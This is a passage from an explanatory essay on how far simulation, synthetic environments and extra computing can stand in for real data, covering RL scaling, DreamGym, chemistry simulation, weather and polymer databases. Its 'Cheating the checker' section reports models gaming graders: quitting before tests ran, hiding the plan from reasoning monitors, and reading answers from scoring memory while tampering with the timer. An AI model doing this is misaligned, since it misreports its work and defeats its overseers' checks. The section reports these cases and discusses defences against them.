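That ceiling applies to one model and one set of problems. More compute in this experiment meant more passes through the same 52,000 problems, so it didn't test the effect of a growing supply of new ones. Khatri and colleagues found several ways to raise the ceiling. Letting the model write up to 32,000 tokens instead of 14,000 slowed its early progress but improved its final accuracy. A larger model, Llama 4 Scout, overtook the small one with a sixth of the reinforcement-learning compute. Changing the numerical precision raised the ceiling of an early version of the method from 0.52 to 0.61.

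The predictions may be less reliable elsewhere. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) fitted similar curves to other models in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, and the curves' accuracy depended on the mix of training problems and the subject being tested.

### When a model plays the part of the environment

Some environments are exact but awkward to train in. A real shopping website is slow, its pages change, and an agent can't always undo a deletion. In *Scaling Agent Learning via Experience Synthesis*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) replaced such environments with a language model that imitates them. In their system, DreamGym, the agent chooses a button to click, and the model describes the page that would appear and decides whether the agent has completed the task. It bases its answers on the earlier steps and on records of similar situations.

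DreamGym also generates new tasks by varying those at which the agent sometimes succeeds and sometimes fails, since the agent learns the most from these. Without the new tasks, the agent's success rate on WebShop, a shopping test, fell from 63.9 to 57.3 per cent.

Chen and colleagues trained agents with three to eight billion parameters and tested them in the original environments. The results for Llama 3.1 8B, trained with GRPO, are typical:

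| Success rate in the original environment | 80,000 real steps | DreamGym only | DreamGym, then 5,000 real steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop (online shopping) | 65.0% | 63.9% | 75.0% |
| ALFWorld (household tasks) | 70.9% | 66.3% | 75.9% |
| WebArena (realistic websites) | 6.1% | 9.1% | 9.7% |

Training agents first in DreamGym's imitation and then in the real environment gave the best results here, with a sixteenth of the real steps. Training only in the imitation was less reliable. On ALFWorld, it left one agent almost nine points worse than training in the real environment would have. For WebArena, the paper's text reports success rates above 30 per cent, but its table shows between 9 and 15 per cent for agents trained only in DreamGym.

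DreamGym also needed real data. Its imitating model learned from recordings of agents using the original environments, which the "DreamGym only" column leaves out. But it needed fairly few recordings. With 10,000 recorded steps, it could train an agent to succeed on WebShop more than half the time. Learned video worlds apply the same idea to robots, where mistakes in the imitation matter more.

In a more ambitious project, Microsoft researchers simulated office work. *Synthetic Computers at Scale for Long-Horizon Productivity Simulation* (Ge, Peng and colleagues, 2026) describes 1,000 imaginary workers, each with a computer containing about 112 files. One worker is a financial adviser in Denver with client records, spreadsheets and several drafts of the same report. A language model set each worker about a month of tasks and played their colleagues, some of whom held back useful documents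 or supplied figures with deliberate mistakes. An AI agent then did the work, taking an average of 2,272 turns and 8.6 hours for each simulated month.

The researchers used 900 of these simulations to write advice for each occupation, such as checking that a figure is the same in the spreadsheet and the slides. They then gave the advice to agents on the other 100 computers. The average score rose from 61.6 to 68.6 per cent, and 83 of the 100 agents did better than they had without it. Advice from only 10 simulations did not help, while advice from 100 improved the results on 64 computers.

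This suggests that more simulated experience is useful, but the agents' parameters never changed, so the result is not yet evidence about training. The computers' files and folders behave like real ones, but one language model invented the colleagues and another graded the work. An agent trained this way could therefore learn to do what a language model scores highly, which may differ from what a good financial adviser would do.

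### Experiments on AI models themselves

Machine-learning research is unusual because its experiments take place inside computers. A researcher who trains a small model with a new method gets a real result about that model, with no gap between simulation and reality. An AI system could in principle run thousands of these experiments and learn from the results.

Computers can reproduce a small training experiment exactly, but developers want to know what will happen in much larger models, and large experiments still take a lot of computing. Khatri and colleagues found that some methods that looked better in short runs did worse in long ones. Their curves help to identify these methods early, but each of the main comparisons still took 16,000 GPU-hours.

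Anthropic's results show a similar contrast. The company has asked successive models to speed up the code that trains a small AI model. In June 2026 it reported that the speed-up had grown from about 3 times to about 52 times. Yet in September it found no sustained doubling in its overall pace of progress. METR's estimate of a speed-up at Anthropic covered only well-specified tasks, and making code run faster is one of the best-specified tasks in research. Researchers also have to decide which ideas to test, and they have to wait for large training runs to finish. If rewriting code takes a fifth of a project's time, doing it instantly shortens the project by only a fifth.

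### How little each attempt teaches

In the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, the philosopher Toby Ord argues that reinforcement learning is a very inefficient way to get information into a model. He estimates that GPT-4 could store about 3 bits per token of its training text, and takes this as a rough guide to how much it learned from each token. At that rate, a model could learn about 42,000 bits from 14,000 tokens of text. A 14,000-token attempt at a mathematics problem, marked only right or wrong, provides at most one bit. If the model succeeds once in a hundred attempts, the average is 0.08 bits per attempt, by the entropy formula used earlier for noisy tests.

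Developers can get more information from each attempt by choosing problems of medium difficulty, since the model learns most from problems it could either solve or fail. Khatri and colleagues stopped using problems once the model solved them at least 90 per cent of the time, which raised the level of performance that training could eventually reach. Some systems also learn from more than the final result. AlphaZero's 44 million game results contain at most 70 million bits, about nine megabytes, but for every position it trained on, its search also provided better move probabilities than the network's own. Most language models have no equivalent of this search.

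The bits also differ in value, because much of the information in ordinary text is about its exact wording or facts the model will never need, while the single bit from a checked answer is about the skill the developer wants. This helps explain why a small amount of reinforcement learning can change a model so much. DeepSeek's R1-Zero, an early reasoning model, used only 3.75 per cent as much compute for reinforcement learning as for its earlier training on text.

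But in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, Ord also uses published scores for OpenAI's reasoning models to estimate that matching the gain from letting a model think 100 times longer takes 10,000 times more reinforcement-learning compute. He argues that companies could afford such increases only because they started from a low base. A run 10,000 times larger than Khatri and colleagues' longest would take a billion GPU-hours, or nearly 14 months on 100,000 GPUs.

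But a developer pays for training once and for longer thinking every time someone uses the model, so expensive training can still be worthwhile for a model with millions of users. Ord's argument is a strong reason to doubt that gains from this kind of training will continue at their recent pace, but it doesn't show that they will stop.

### Cheating the checker

An exact environment computes the result of every action correctly, but its checker may still reward the wrong thing. In 2025, OpenAI researchers reported that a model practising on programming tasks had learned to make its program quit before the tests ran, which the checker counted as a pass. When they penalised the model for planning such tricks in its written reasoning, it learned to cheat without mentioning the plan.

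METR found a similar problem the same year when it asked OpenAI's o3 model to write a fast program for a graphics chip. The model's program found the correct answer in the scoring software's memory, returned it, and interfered with the timer. A speed-up in training code is therefore meaningful only if someone has confirmed the code still does the same job.

Training makes rare flaws important. Cheng and colleagues' runs were modest, with 200 rounds of 512 problems and 16 attempts at each, but still came to about 1.6 million attempts. A trick that an untrained model would find once in 100,000 attempts could turn up about 16 times, and each success would make the model more likely to use it again.

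Developers can fix the flaws they discover, keep some tests hidden, and separate the scoring software from the agent. These measures work best when the goal is exact. No sequence of legal chess moves can produce a false checkmate, and Lean's core is small enough for experts to inspect closely. Software tests are weaker because they cover only some of what users want. Reed notes that AI graders accept some solutions that human maintainers would reject, and a model rewarded only for passing the check may learn to produce such solutions.

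### Whether the skills spread

Training a model on problems that a program can check would be much more useful if it also made the model better at work that no program can check. The evidence so far is mixed. Research from 2025 found that training on mathematics could improve a model's results in other subjects, and that reinforcement learning damaged other skills less than training a model to copy worked solutions. Cheng and colleagues trained two models, Alibaba's Qwen3 14B and Google's Gemma 3 12B, on the same 48,000 mathematics problems. Both improved at mathematics, but on many other tasks one got better while the other got worse. Adding 5,000 programming problems to Qwen's training improved its programming, but not all of its other skills.

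Their explanation is that training mostly changes which strategies a model prefers. The model improves at other tasks that need a strategy that also works in mathematics, but it may have learned to avoid strategies that only work elsewhere. In a sample of 240 questions, Qwen used an average of 3.2 strategies per question before training and 2.7 afterwards.

This narrowing has a drawback even within mathematics. After training, the models were usually more likely to solve a problem at the first attempt, but solved fewer problems than before when allowed 1,024 attempts at each. A model that only gets better at picking its most reliable method will eventually stop improving.

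Some results look more like the discovery of new methods. About 13 per cent of the trained Qwen's answers used a strategy that appeared in none of the original model's 16 answers to the same question. On one programming problem, the original model always compared every pair of positions directly, while the trained model used a faster search in 11 of its 16 answers. The original model might have found that search in a larger sample, so this doesn't prove that the strategy was new. On a difficult puzzle called BoxNet, though, the share of problems that Qwen solved at least once in 1,024 attempts rose from 34 to 51 per cent after training on mathematics alone.

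Most of these tests still have answers that a computer can check. DreamGym's agents also did well when they moved from one kind of website to another, but did much worse when they moved from websites to household tasks.

The synthetic computers provide a test closer to ordinary work. Ge and colleagues gave the advice from their simulations to an agent working on GDPVal, a public set of 220 professional tasks with its own marking guides. The agent did better with the advice than without it on 105 tasks and worse on 67. This is modest evidence that simulated experience can help with work that has no exact answer, though a language model again judged the results.

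## What accurate physical simulation costs in computing power

A program can update a chessboard exactly by changing a few numbers, but an exact simulation of a molecule needs far more numbers than any computer can hold. Programmers therefore have to approximate, and better approximations usually take much more computing. Chemistry shows this well because physicists know the governing equation and researchers have measured the errors in each approximation.

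### Why nobody solves the exact equation

Electrons hold atoms together, and the Schrödinger equation describes how they behave. Its solution, the wavefunction, assigns a number to every possible arrangement of the electrons, from which physicists can work out how likely that arrangement is. Electrons repel one another, so the likely position of each one depends on where all the others are, and a program can't treat them separately. If it divides space into a grid with K points along each dimension, one electron can be in K³ places, and N electrons have

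K^(3N)

possible arrangements. With ten points per dimension, one electron needs 1,000 numbers and two need a million. For the 28 electrons in a unit of table salt, the example mentioned earlier, the total is 10^84, and ten points is a very coarse grid.

Each extra electron multiplies the computing required by 1,000. A computer a thousand times bigger could handle only one more electron, and the trillionfold increase in Kokotajlo's thought experiment would allow four more. Isaac King's plan to simulate physics needs approximations no matter how much computing power he has.

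### What the approximations get wrong

The standard approximation is density functional theory (DFT). In 1964 Pierre Hohenberg and Walter Kohn proved that the lowest energy of a group of electrons depends only on their density at each point in space. On the grid with ten points along each axis, describing the density takes 1,000 numbers, however many electrons there are. A DFT program starts with a guess at the density, calculates how the electrons would arrange themselves in response, and repeats the calculation with the updated density until it stops changing.

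The proof doesn't provide the whole formula for the energy. Nobody knows the exact form of the exchange-correlation functional, which covers the subtler quantum effects between electrons. Chemists choose from hundreds of approximations to it. Norbert Schuch and Frank Verstraete showed in 2009 that computing the exact functional for every system is probably too hard even for quantum computers, but their result covers the worst cases, and real molecules may be much easier.

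The simplest functional, called LDA, treats the electrons around each point as part of a uniform gas, and the computing it needs grows roughly as N³. A more accurate method for some properties, called GW, grows roughly as N⁴ in its usual form. Suppose a 128-core computer takes one minute to run LDA on 100 electrons, and that the two methods differ only in that power:

| Electrons | Method that grows as N³ | Method that grows as N⁴ |
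|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 minute | 100 minutes |
| 1,000 | 17 hours | 2 years |
| 10,000 | 2 years | 19,000 years |

Real programs don't follow these powers exactly, and programmers have since found versions of GW whose computing time grows more slowly. But a method that works well on a small crystal can easily need too much computing power for a large one.

LDA often gives a band gap of half the true value or less. GW is slower and more accurate, but it also makes errors. When Mark van Schilfgaarde and colleagues tested it in 2006, a quick version missed some band gaps by 20 per cent or more. A fuller version did much better but was still off by 7 per cent for calcium oxide, 8 per cent for diamond and 11 per cent for zinc oxide. The band gap sets the colour of an LED, so an error of 10 per cent can mean predicting yellow light from an LED that is actually green. Later methods have reduced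 these errors, usually with more computation.

Chemists measure energies in kilocalories per mole (kcal/mol) and call an error below about 1 kcal/mol "chemical accuracy". At room temperature, an error of 1 kcal/mol in the energy barrier to a reaction changes its predicted speed about fivefold, and an error of 3 changes it about 160-fold. *Accurate and scalable exchange-correlation with deep learning* (Luise, Huang and colleagues, 2025) compares popular functionals on a standard set of 55 chemical tests. A fairly simple one, revPBE, had an error of 8.35 kcal/mol. The best of the widely used ones, ωB97M-V, had an error of 3.23, but the computation it needs grows as the fourth power of the system's size. These errors are averages that give more weight to tests with small energies, so they are better for ranking functionals than for judging how far each is from chemical accuracy.

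An inaccurate simulation can still save a lot of laboratory work. Suppose 10 of 10,000 candidate materials have the property an engineer wants, and a simulation keeps 9 of them but also 5 per cent of the rest. The laboratory then tests about 500 materials instead of 10,000. But about 98 per cent of the 500 will fail, which Luise and colleagues describe as a common problem in practice.

### The price of one calculation

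Open Molecules 2025, a dataset from a project led by Meta and Berkeley Lab, is a good guide to how much computing DFT takes in bulk. Levine, Shuaibi and colleagues (2025), in *The Open Molecules 2025 (OMol25) Dataset, Evaluations, and Models*, describe more than 140 million calculations on groups of 2 to 350 atoms, averaging about 50. They used the ωB97M-V functional because only functionals that need much more computing are consistently more accurate. The whole dataset took 6.6 billion core-hours (one core-hour is one processor core running for an hour), or about 47 per calculation. Berkeley Lab's rounder launch figures, six billion hours and 100 million calculations, give 60.

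If a core-hour costs two cents, each calculation costs a little under a dollar and the whole Open Molecules dataset about $130 million. Meta probably paid less, because it ran nearly all of the calculations on servers that would otherwise have been idle. According to slides from Berkeley Lab, earlier DFT datasets took around 400 million core-hours each, so Open Molecules took more than ten times as many. It leaves out polymers, which other databases such as PolyOmics cover.

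Larger molecules cost much more. Levine and colleagues say that the cost of DFT grows roughly with the cube of the number of electrons. If 50 atoms take 47 core-hours, a protein of 5,000 atoms would take a million times as much, or 47 million core-hours. (This is probably too high, since a few large systems pull up the average, but even a tenth of it would be a lot for one molecule.)

That would give the energy of the protein in a single frozen position. To simulate movement, researchers use molecular dynamics, in which a program calculates the force on every atom, moves the atoms slightly, and calculates the forces again. Chemical bonds vibrate so quickly that each step can cover only about a femtosecond, a millionth of a billionth of a second. A microsecond therefore takes a billion steps, and many proteins need longer than that to fold. At 47 core-hours a step, simulating one microsecond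 for just 50 atoms would take about seven times as much computing as all of Open Molecules. Programs can reduce the computing needed by starting each step from the previous density, but not by nearly enough to make such a simulation practical.

### Training a network to imitate DFT

A surrogate model avoids most of this cost by learning to predict what DFT would have calculated. Wood, Dzamba and colleagues (2025), in *UMA*, trained a family of these models at Meta on Open Molecules and four other datasets, close to 500 million structures in all. The network receives the position and element of each atom, the total charge, and a label for the DFT settings it should imitate. Each atom's entry in the network then exchanges information with those of its neighbours within 6 ångströms (0.6 nanometres) for several rounds, and the network outputs an energy E. The force on atom i is the slope of that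 energy as the atom moves:

F_i = −∂E/∂r_i

During training, software compares the network's predicted energy and forces with the DFT results and adjusts the network to reduce the difference. Forces provide more training data from each computationally demanding DFT calculation, because a 50-atom molecule has one energy but 150 force components, three for each atom.

Wood and colleagues first trained the models to predict forces directly, which is quicker, and then retrained them to derive the forces from the energy. Without the second stage, simulated atoms could slowly gain or lose energy for no physical reason.

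The computing needed to run such a model grows only in proportion to the number of atoms. Wood and colleagues say the model reduces hours of calculation to less than a second, and Berkeley Lab puts the speed-up at 10,000 times. Generating the training data takes most of the computing. If a core does ten billion operations a second, generating Open Molecules took about 2 × 10^23 FLOP, some 20 times what Wood and colleagues allotted to a training run on all five datasets. But that computing is soon spread over many uses, since simulating a single microsecond requires running the model a billion times.

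Even so, the simulation is very slow compared with nature. The newest small UMA model can calculate 24 steps a second for 1,000 atoms on one Nvidia H100, a common AI chip. At a femtosecond per step, simulating one microsecond takes about 16 months, roughly 40 trillion times longer than the event itself. Position Space claims the opposite, that physical interaction is at least a million times slower than simulating it. That may be true of simulations that ignore atoms, such as those of a building under load. A developer could also produce plenty of data by simulating thousands of molecules on thousands of chips, but each simulated microsecond would take just as long.

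Surrogates are also much more accurate on some questions than others. Levine and colleagues found that the best models compared different shapes of the same molecule with an error below 0.1 kcal/mol. Errors were mostly between 3 and 5 kcal/mol for the energy needed to add or remove an electron, and between about 6 and 10 for changes in the electrons' magnetic state (their spin). Several models did badly when molecules were far apart, because they can't pass information directly between atoms farther apart than the cut-off distance.

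### Learning from a better teacher

Levine and colleagues measured these errors against DFT, so they leave out the errors in DFT itself. The full error has two parts:

surrogate − reality = (surrogate − DFT) + (DFT − reality)

Training on more DFT calculations can reduce a surrogate's error in imitating DFT almost to nothing, but it does not reduce the error in DFT itself. A surrogate that imitated the ωB97M-V functional perfectly would still have an error of 3.23 kcal/mol on the standard tests. For ordinary crystals, the models learn from PBE, an older and simpler functional.

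Microsoft's Skala is meant to reduce the second part. Luise and colleagues trained a small neural network, with about 385,000 parameters, to serve as the exchange-correlation functional inside an otherwise normal DFT program. Known physics still supplies most of the energy, so the network learns only a correction. For molecules unlike those in its training data, this should make it more reliable than a surrogate that predicts the whole energy.

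Skala was trained on about 400,000 energy differences, most of which came from methods far more accurate than DFT. The computing required by the main method, CCSD(T), grows as N⁷, where N is the size of the molecule, so doubling the size takes 128 times as much computing. The method is therefore practical only for small molecules, and researchers rely on Skala to extend its accuracy to larger ones.

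Training was complicated because a functional affects its own input. The DFT program keeps adjusting the density until it agrees with the functional, so a bad functional would produce a bad density and then calculate an energy from it. Luise and colleagues first trained Skala to give the right energies for fixed densities from an older functional, B3LYP. In a shorter second stage, they trained it on densities it had produced itself. The energies and the densities improved together, which suggests that Skala was not simply cancelling one error with another.

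| Functional | Growth in cost | Error on the standard tests (kcal/mol) |
|---|---|---|
| revPBE | N³ | 8.35 |
| B97M-V | N³ | 5.56 |
| ωB97M-V (used for Open Molecules) | N⁴ | 3.23 |
| Skala 1.1 | N³ | 2.80 |

Skala came first on 32 of the 55 tests. Luise and colleagues had removed from the training data every molecule of more than two atoms that matched one in the tests, so Skala could not have memorised the answers. On a graphics chip, Skala's part of the calculation took at most 30 per cent longer than a standard N³ functional's, while two popular N⁴ functionals took three to six times as long as Skala. Skala also became more accurate as they added more varied chemistry to the training data.

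The Skala functional is real progress, though it is only modestly more accurate than ωB97M-V, and the larger gain is in the computing power it saves. It reached chemical accuracy on the energy needed to pull apart 183 small, fairly simple molecules, with an average error of 0.92 kcal/mol. But on a set of problems in which DFT wrongly makes an electron repel itself, its error was 12.7 kcal/mol, against 8.7 for the older functional M06-2X. It has had very little training on metals such as iron. Some of the hardest molecules have electrons so strongly entangled that CCSD(T) is unreliable too, and Luise and colleagues say that producing accurate data for these will take new methods and more computing.

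Luise and colleagues suggest using Skala to produce data for the next generation of surrogates. Those models would learn from more accurate data than today's do, but their own errors would add to those of Skala and CCSD(T). *Native implementation of the machine-learned Skala exchange-correlation functional in CP2K* (2026) brings Skala to CP2K, a program that chemists use for liquids and solids as well as single molecules. Since Skala was trained on atoms and molecules, its accuracy in solids will need separate tests.

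### Weather and the limits of measurement

Weather forecasters face a different problem. They have good equations and large computers, but they can't measure the whole atmosphere accurately. By the formula for chaotic systems given earlier, if errors double every 1.5 days, starting with measurements ten times better extends a useful forecast by

1.5 × log₂(10) ≈ 5 days

and another five days would need measurements a hundred times better than today's. Fuqing Zhang and colleagues reached a similar result with two detailed global weather models. They estimated that cutting the starting error to a tenth would extend forecasts of day-to-day weather, now useful for about ten days, by at most five, even with a nearly perfect model. Two other meteorologists, Žagar and Szunyogh, questioned the experiments, and Zhang's team answered them in *Reply to “Comments on ‘What Is the Predictability Limit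 of Midlatitude Weather?’”* (2020).

*Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning* (2025) gives a more optimistic estimate. It uses GraphCast, a DeepMind neural network that forecasts the weather without solving the usual equations, and finds that forecasts could stay useful for about 30 days if their starting conditions were chosen very precisely. Nobody yet knows how to find those conditions when a forecast is made. The estimate may also be too high, because small errors don't grow rapidly at first in GraphCast, as they do in detailed physical models. From the third day, GraphCast's errors double about once a day, and at that rate measurements ten times more accurate would extend the forecast by only 3.3 days.

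Chaos is less of a problem for making training data than for forecasting. A simulated storm that never happened can still teach a model how storms develop, if the physics is right. Molecular dynamics can likewise give the correct density of a liquid without getting each atom's path right.

GraphCast's own training data came from reanalysis, which combines simulation with observation. A weather model first predicts the state of the atmosphere a few hours ahead, and software then corrects the prediction with measurements from weather stations, balloons, aircraft and satellites. For a single temperature, the correction is

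best estimate = prediction + w × (measurement − prediction)

where w depends on which of the two is more reliable. If the model predicts 12°C with a typical error of 2 degrees, and a thermometer reads 15°C with a typical error of 1 degree, w is 2²/(2² + 1²) = 0.8 and the best estimate is 14.4°C. The next prediction starts from the corrected state. The model also carries information to places without instruments, so a measurement over the coast today improves the estimate for the open sea tomorrow.

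DeepMind trained GraphCast on 39 years of reanalysis data from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts. In 2023 it reported that GraphCast beat the centre's main physical model on 90 per cent of test measures. A surrogate trained only on that model's forecasts would also have learned its mistakes, many of which reanalysis had corrected using measurements. This is probably the best example of simulated data helping an AI system to predict the real world, and it depended on decades of continuous measurement.

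### Chips built for less precise arithmetic

A developer with a large stock of AI chips can't automatically use all of their computing power for simulation. Language models work well with rough numbers, so chip designers have devoted most of the space on these chips to low-precision arithmetic. BF16, a common low-precision format, keeps only two or three significant digits. Many physical simulations use double precision, which keeps about 16.

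The extra digits can matter in DFT. The total energy of a 50-atom organic molecule is around 600,000 kcal/mol, and chemists want to compare such totals to within 1 kcal/mol. Rounding the total to BF16 could change it by more than 2,000. Single precision, with about seven digits, would introduce an error of only about 0.04, but a calculation involves a huge number of operations, and the errors can build up.

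Surrogates need less precision than DFT but more than language models. Wood and colleagues found that training in BF16 alone made UMA's results up to 20 to 50 per cent less accurate, depending on the task. Doing most of the training in BF16 and the final stage in single precision restored the lost accuracy. Surrogates therefore suit AI chips fairly well, but the calculations that supply their training data do not. Meta ran the calculations for Open Molecules on ordinary processors.

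The speed gap between BF16 and double precision has widened. Nvidia's H100 can do about 990 trillion operations a second in BF16 and up to 67 trillion in double precision, a ratio of about 15. The later Blackwell Ultra, which Nvidia designed mainly for running AI models, can do little more than one trillion in double precision, less than a thousandth of its BF16 rate.

Software can recover some of the lost speed by building one precise multiplication out of several rough ones. To multiply 1,234 by 5,678 with hardware that handles only two-digit numbers, a program can split them into 12 and 34, and 56 and 78. It then does four small multiplications and adds the results with the right number of zeros:

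12 × 56 × 10,000 + (12 × 78 + 34 × 56) × 100 + 34 × 78 = 7,006,652

The Ozaki scheme multiplies whole tables of double-precision numbers using lower-precision arithmetic. With 8-bit arithmetic, it splits each number into about eight pieces and needs around 36 small multiplications for each full one. An H100 can do nearly 2,000 trillion 8-bit operations a second, so emulation would give about 55 trillion double-precision operations a second, slightly fewer than the chip's own double-precision circuits can do. Emulation is more useful on chips with weaker double-precision circuits. For its new Rubin chip, Nvidia advertises 33 trillion double-precision operations a second in hardware and up to 200 trillion with emulation.

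The higher figure applies only to multiplying large tables of numbers. DFT programs do a lot of this, but weather models and many fluid simulations spend much of their time fetching numbers from memory, which emulation doesn't speed up. Some of these can run at lower precision instead. In 2021 the European weather centre switched its forecasts from double to single precision, which cut computing time by about 40 per cent with no loss of accuracy. The centre used the saving to add layers of atmosphere to its model.

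## How far simulated materials data improves real predictions

A model trained on an inaccurate simulation can still make good predictions if a few real measurements are enough to correct it. *Scaling Law of Sim2Real Transfer Learning in Expanding Computational Materials Databases* (Minami, Hayashi and colleagues, 2024) measures how well this works for polymers, the long-chain molecules in plastics and rubber. The researchers trained neural networks on simulated properties, retrained them on measured ones, and recorded how their error in predicting the properties of real polymers changed as they added more of each kind of data.

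### The law and the transfer gap

They used a formula that Mikami, Fukumizu and colleagues had derived earlier and tested on image recognition:

error ≤ (A n^−α + B) m^−β + ε

Here n is the number of simulated examples and m is the number of real measurements. The other letters are non-negative constants that researchers estimate from the results.

More simulations reduce the part of the error given by A n^−α, but not the part given by B. If α is 0.265, ten times as many simulations reduce A n^−α by 46 per cent. Both parts are multiplied by m^−β, so more measurements reduce both. The last constant, ε, is the error that would remain even with unlimited data of both kinds, for instance because the measurements are noisy or the model's input leaves out something important.

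A laboratory often has a fixed set of measurements and can only add simulations. The formula then becomes

error ≤ D n^−α + C, where D = A m^−β and C = B m^−β + ε

C is the transfer gap, the error on real materials that remains no matter how much simulated data a developer adds. A more faithful simulator or a better training method should shrink it. Collecting more measurements also shrinks it, but never below ε.

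The theory sets an upper limit on the average squared error, under certain assumptions. Minami and colleagues fitted the same formula to the average absolute error, which the proof doesn't cover, and found that it described their polymer results fairly well.

### Seventy thousand simulated polymers

The simulated data came from RadonPy, a program that automates molecular dynamics simulations. For each polymer, it fills a box with ten chains, about 10,000 atoms, then repeatedly heats, cools and squeezes them until they settle, and calculates the polymer's properties. A group of companies and universities used it to simulate about 70,000 polymers, many of them generated by software that imitates the structures of known ones.

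The neural network takes 190 numbers that describe the polymer's repeating unit and outputs one property. Minami and colleagues first trained it on simulated polymers, varying the number from 100 to the full set. They then fine-tuned it, which means they continued the training, on measurements from PoLyInfo, a database compiled from published papers. They used 80 per cent of the measured polymers for fine-tuning and the rest for testing, and repeated this 500 times with different random splits.

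| Property | Measured polymers | Error as simulations increased |
|---|---|---|
| Density | 607 | Kept falling |
| Refractive index | 234 | Kept falling |
| Heat capacity | 104 | Fell more slowly after about 10,000 |
| Thermal conductivity | 39 | Levelled off at about 10,000 |

For all four properties, networks that had first learned from simulations did better than networks trained on measurements alone.

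RadonPy calculates density and refractive index accurately, which probably explains why more simulations kept improving predictions of these properties. Its values for thermal conductivity are less reliable because they depend heavily on how the chains are arranged at the start. But only 39 polymers were split into about 31 for fine-tuning and 8 for testing, so the error for thermal conductivity may have levelled off because there were too few measurements. In the formula, a small m makes the transfer gap larger even if the simulator is good.

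The error in predicting refractive index fell steadily but very slowly. The fitted α was 0.0145, so ten times as many simulations would reduce the error by about 3 per cent, and halving it would take about 6 × 10^20 times as many. The error had not started to level off within the range tested, so the fit could not reliably estimate a floor. The fitted transfer gap of practically zero is therefore not evidence that enough simulation would give perfect predictions.

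In the 2025 journal version of the study, Minami and colleagues also tested whether simulations help more when the simulated polymers resemble the measured ones in structure. They found no significant difference.

### One measurement or 221 simulations

For density, Minami and colleagues varied both kinds of data and fitted the whole formula:

error = (0.0192 + 0.338 n^−0.265) m^−0.239 + 0.0535

With 71,068 simulations and 601 measurements, n^−0.265 is 0.0518 and m^−0.239 is 0.217, so the error is

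(0.0192 + 0.0175) × 0.217 + 0.0535 ≈ 0.0615

The constant ε accounts for 87 per cent of this error. Unlimited simulation would reduce the error by only 6 per cent, to 0.0577. That contradicts a simpler fit in the same study, which varied only the simulations and suggested that the error in density would approach zero. Estimates of the transfer gap depend heavily on how researchers fit the curve.

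According to the formula, one more simulation at this point reduces the error by 1.41 × 10^−8, and one more measurement reduces it by 3.13 × 10^−6. One more measurement therefore reduces the error about as much as 221 more simulations.

Economists call this a marginal rate of substitution, and it changes with the amount of each kind of data someone already has. Putting other numbers of simulations into the formula, with 601 measurements each time, gives:

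| Simulations | Error | Simulations that one more measurement is worth |
|---|---|---|
| 7,107 | 0.0646 | about 17 |
| 71,068 | 0.0615 | about 221 |
| 710,680 | 0.0597 | about 3,200 |

The last row extrapolates well beyond the data, but the trend is clear. Each extra simulation improves the network less than the one before, so measurements become more valuable relative to simulations. Measurements are also worth more when they are scarce. With 71,068 simulations but only 60 measurements, one more measurement would be worth about 2,200 simulations. By the same formula, a laboratory that increased its measurements fifteenfold, from 601 to about 9,000, would do as well as one that kept 601 and had unlimited simulations.

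In a second test, predicting how readily polymers mix with solvents, Minami and colleagues found an exchange rate of 109. They used about 9,000 simulated polymer-solvent pairs, calculated with a DFT-based method, and 1,190 measurements. This time the network learned from both kinds of data at once, and each made the other more useful. In the formula for fine-tuning, by contrast, having more of one kind makes the other less useful. The training method may therefore affect the exchange rate as much as the simulator does.

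The benefit varied between polymer families in this test. Adding simulations greatly improved predictions for polystyrenes, even though the simulations themselves predicted polystyrenes poorly. It made almost no difference for polyacrylamides, but there were only 29 measurements of those.

### A hundred million node-hours

The same researchers and their partners then built a much larger database. Yoshida, Hayashi and colleagues (2025), in *Omics-scale polymer computational database transferable to real-world artificial intelligence applications*, describe PolyOmics, which covers more than 100,000 polymers. About 260 people from 48 institutions worked on it, and over four years it used about 100 million node-hours on Fugaku, a Japanese supercomputer. (A node-hour is one of the machine's 48-core processors running for an hour.)

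Researchers used PolyOmics to test whether simulations of one property help to predict another. They paired each of 43 simulated properties with each of 61 measured ones and trained networks on all 2,623 pairs. By their test, simulated data improved predictions for 635 pairs, or about a quarter. It clearly made predictions worse for fewer than 7 per cent.

Yoshida and colleagues describe the 635 pairs as cases of scaling, but their test was fairly easy to pass. They fitted a curve to each pair's error and averaged it between 100 and 100,000 simulations. A pair passed if this average was at least 5 per cent below the error of a network trained only on measurements. A pair whose error dropped early and then levelled off could pass, and with so many pairs and a fixed threshold, some probably passed by luck.

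Simulated data improved predictions of how fast a polymer crystallises and how much stress it can take before it deforms permanently, even though both are hard or impossible to simulate directly at the level of atoms. One useful source was the radius of gyration, which measures how far a coiled chain spreads out. Chains that spread further tend to tangle more, and tangling affects a plastic's strength, so a network that has learned to predict the spread has already learned something relevant to strength.

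Minami and colleagues found clearer evidence that transfer depends on shared physics, in a test that used no simulations. They trained a network on measured thermal conductivities of inorganic compounds, then fine-tuned it to predict electrical conductivity. In metals, electrons carry both heat and current, so the two properties rise and fall together. More thermal data steadily improved predictions for compounds that follow this rule but did not improve them for those that depart furthest from it.

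### The price of a measurement in computing time

Combining the two studies gives a rough upper bound on what a measurement is worth in computing time. If PolyOmics took 100 million node-hours for 100,000 polymers, each polymer took up to 1,000. One measurement of density, worth 221 simulations, would then be worth up to

221 × 1,000 ≈ 220,000 node-hours

That is 25 years on one node, or nine days on a thousand. It would cost about $210,000 at two cents per core-hour, the price assumed earlier for DFT.

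The true figure is lower, probably by a large factor. The 100 million node-hours also covered simulations of 23,361 small molecules, of polymers in alternating electric fields, and of stretched polymers. Even for an ordinary polymer, much of the computation was for properties other than density. Someone who wanted only the density could stop once the simulated chains had settled, and skip the separate runs for thermal conductivity and the temperature at which the polymer turns glassy.

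Each simulation in the main part of PolyOmics gives many properties and can be reused for many prediction tasks, whereas a density measurement gives one number. Dividing the cost of the simulations among all those tasks would be fairer, but nobody has calculated an exchange rate that way.

Still, one hundredth of the upper bound would be about $2,000, which seems a lot for measuring the density of a plastic that is already available. If chemists must first work out how to make the polymer, the measurement could easily cost more. Simulation therefore looks most worthwhile for materials that are hard to make and for properties that are slow to measure.

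The Institute of Statistical Mathematics' *A New Horizon in Data-Driven Materials Research* (2025) recommends using the scaling curves to decide when more simulation has stopped helping and computing time should move to other projects. For thermal conductivity, more simulation stopped helping at about 10,000 polymers, less than a tenth of the present database.

### Whether computed materials resemble real ones

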